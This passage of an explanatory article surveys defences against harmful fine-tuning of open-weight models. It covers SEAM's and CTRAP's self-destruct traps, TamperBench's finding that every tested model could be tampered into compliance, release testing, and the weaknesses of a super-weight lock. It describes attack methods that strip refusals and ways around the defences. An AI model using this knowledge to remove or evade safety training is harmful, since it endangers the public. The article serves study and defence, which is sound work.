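To test SEAM, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at learning rates from low to high. Harmfulness here is a classifier's average score for the model's answers to harmful requests, and ability is average accuracy on four standard tests. The results after harmful training are averages of 20 runs:

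| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful training | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under weak training, the protected model kept refusing and lost a little ability. Under strong training, its ability fell to about the level of guessing, and it answered requests with long strings of "the", "to", "a" and punctuation marks. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shifted its predictions towards the same kinds of token.

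The opposing gradients seem to cause the collapse. When the team made β 100 times smaller, strong training that would otherwise have destroyed the model gave it a harmfulness of 67.5 and left its ability at 47.3.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 for harmfulness and above 30 for ability. They report that no attack in their main series achieved this, but three of their other results meet the definition. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for ability in one test, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.6 and 35.5 in another. Llama 2 7B scored 11.7 and 49.7 after harmful training on topics that SEAM's own training had left out. The protection was still considerable, since the unprotected models scored 77.4, 78.0 and 27.1 for harmfulness in the same tests.

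Harmful training doesn't always trigger the collapse either. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, the protected model's ability stayed at 50.8. Even without the collapse, its harmfulness rose only to 9.5.

### A trap that ends in one word

SEAM doesn't specify what the ruined model should be like. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, do. They want harmful training to produce a model that repeats one fixed token, such as "error", whatever the input. Their collapse loss is

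ℓ_collapse(θ) = average of −ln p(e | preceding text)

where e is the fixed token. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.9 everywhere, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.0001, the loss is about 9.2.

Minimising this loss directly would wreck the model at once. CTRAP instead minimises it at the point the weights would reach after one step of harmful training:

ℓ(θ; safety examples) + λ ℓ_collapse(θ − α ∇ℓ(θ; harmful examples))

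The first term in CTRAP's loss is ordinary safety training, which keeps the released model useful. The second trains the model to collapse after one step of harmful training. This term is computed at the weights that step would produce, whereas SEAM makes two gradients oppose each other at the current weights.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 65.5% of test requests with ordinary safety training, 11.3% with CTRAP, and at least 58% with each of four other defences. With CTRAP, the rate was only 2.5% after 300 examples, so the protection may weaken further with larger sets than the team tried.

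Puzzlingly, the paper treats a rising collapse loss as a sign that the trap has been triggered, but by its own formula the loss should fall as the model collapses. The sample answers do show the intended behaviour, with the model repeating "error" over and over.

CTRAP is intended for a company's fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the company does the training. The company chooses the learning rate, and Yi and colleagues used the same one throughout. Their results therefore don't show whether the trap would work for open weights, where an attacker controls everything.

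### What a collapse costs the attacker

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a Llama 2 7B model that SEAM had destroyed. They trained it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, which were ordinary, harmful or a mixture. Its ability score had fallen from 51.6 to 24.5, and the training never raised it above 25.8. They suggest that a full repair might take about as many resources as training from scratch, but they tested one training recipe on one model. OLMo-1B recovered quickly from the loss of a super weight because the researcher knew which row of the matrix to patch. SEAM acts on all the layers, so there is probably no such obvious place to repair.

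Whether the damage is permanent matters little for an open-weight model, because the attacker still has the original file and can start again after a collapse, having lost only one run. A run in these tests was 250 steps, and Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The defence therefore has to withstand the best of many attempts. The trap is a stronger deterrent on a company's own service, because the customer never holds the weights and the company could notice the ruined model and close the account.

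Honest users seem to lose little. After fine-tuning on news classification, Wang and colleagues' protected Llama 2 7B scored 89.7%, compared with 90.0% for the unprotected model. On school mathematics, the scores were 17.3% and 18.8%. Training on 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive didn't set off the trap, and the protected model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the unprotected one. None of these tests covers an honest user whose data include harmful text, such as a company building a moderation tool. The protection itself also weakened newer models more. Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 61.5 to 55.2 before any fine-tuning.

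A more basic limit is that the trap works only when someone trains the model along the harmful gradient, so other changes to the weights may not trigger it. Wang and colleagues tested one such change, and it removed refusals from the protected model almost as effectively as from the unprotected one. Further training on more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36%, so combining defences may help.

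*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful training is an incomplete standard, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations without training it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) found that defences against harmful fine-tuning are weak against simple methods.

### Testing 21 models the same way

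Defences are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks and metrics. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test defences in the same way. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to disturbing a model's activations as it runs. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences.

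For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers searched over 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's MMLU-Pro score within 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged might look dangerous because it agrees to a harmful request, yet be of little use in carrying it out.

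All 21 models failed, each with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means full and convincing compliance. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Size gave no protection, since Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 in smaller trials. One kind of tampering was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, but its average score was 0.84, barely above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

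The training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect on how harmful the model was after tampering. Qwen3 assistants were somewhat less harmful than their base models, while Llama 3 assistants were slightly more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

The team then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One of the seven, SDD, is related to SEAM and is meant to make a model's answers worse as harmful training proceeds. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the SDD-defended model's average score under malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. SEAM and CTRAP were not among the seven. TamperBench's search would be a good test for them, because it looks for a model that is both harmful and capable, which is what they are supposed to prevent.

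Some defences worked against a much weaker attacker. When the researchers limited harmful training to 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the Booster defence lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought any model below 0.82. Defences like these may be useful on a company's fine-tuning service even though they can't secure published weights.

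TamperBench evaluates a model at the end of each training run. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout the run, which would show whether a self-destructing model loses its refusals before or after its abilities.

### What developers test before release

Few developers report any such tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss described testing the effects of tampering. Developers may do more than they report. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found no sign in public documents that leading developers thoroughly test how dangerous their models are once the safeguards are gone.

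OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse in biology and computer security, then compared the result with other open and closed models. Unlike a refusal rate, this test measures how much harm a capable attacker could do if the safeguards failed completely, and how much of that harm was already possible with other models.

Tse and colleagues recommend making such worst-case tests a condition of release. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They ask developers to consider pruning, editing, merging and compression as well as fine-tuning, and to assume that current safeguards can fail against any of them. If the remaining risk is tolerable only with access controls, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users.

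Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered access through its own servers, and it released the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives a developer time to find problems, but releasing the weights is still irreversible.

### Could one weight serve as a lock?

The removal and repair experiments suggest that withholding a model's super weight would be a poor way to restrict who can use it, though they did not test this directly. The idea comes from the fact that Llama-7B is useless without its super weight. A developer could publish a model with that number set to zero and give the missing value only to approved users.

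The first weakness is that the key is short. A weight stored in 16 bits can take only 65,536 values, whereas modern encryption keys usually have at least 128 bits. A rough guess might even be enough, since Llama 3.3 70B worked almost normally with its critical neurons at half strength.

A locked-out user might not need the missing number, since retraining other weights repaired most of the damage in OLMo-1B. The researcher had the intact model to copy from, which the user wouldn't have, but the billions of remaining weights would still contain nearly everything the model had learned. Researchers have also published the positions of many super weights.

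Any approved user could also pass the number on, and the developer couldn't change it in copies already downloaded, so a leak would make the lock useless in those copies. Even if the number stayed secret, the lock would control who can run the model but not what they use it for, and an unlocked model would be as easy to fine-tune as any other.

A serious lock would have to hide far more than one number. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt a model's weights and manage the keys inside the processor, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on a model near the frontier. Casper and colleagues consider a similar scheme that ties a model to particular secure hardware, and they expect it to be useful for safety only in niche cases. It would exclude people without that hardware, and the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense because users couldn't run it independently.

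### Accidental damage and integrity checks

A storage or memory error might break a model by corrupting a critical weight, though a single random error has only about a one in seven billion chance of hitting Llama-7B's super weight. An error can also turn an ordinary weight into a huge one. Float16, a common 16-bit format, stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the value by less than 0.1%, whereas flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply it by 65,536, turning a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Whether that ruined the model would depend on where the weight was and what it multiplied.

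The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing even one bit produces a different fingerprint. A user can compute the fingerprint of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the developer published. This catches accidental corruption. It also catches changes made by anyone who redistributed the file, as long as the published fingerprint comes from a source the user trusts. Compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes the fingerprint, so each version needs its own.

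A hash of the file can't detect errors that occur after the model has loaded into memory. Error-correcting memory reduces that risk, and a regular perplexity test on a fixed text would reveal a collapse whatever its cause. The test could easily miss a change that affects only refusals, because Llama 2 Chat kept most of its general ability without its safety-critical weights. A hash also can't stop someone who holds the weights from changing the file and ignoring the mismatch.
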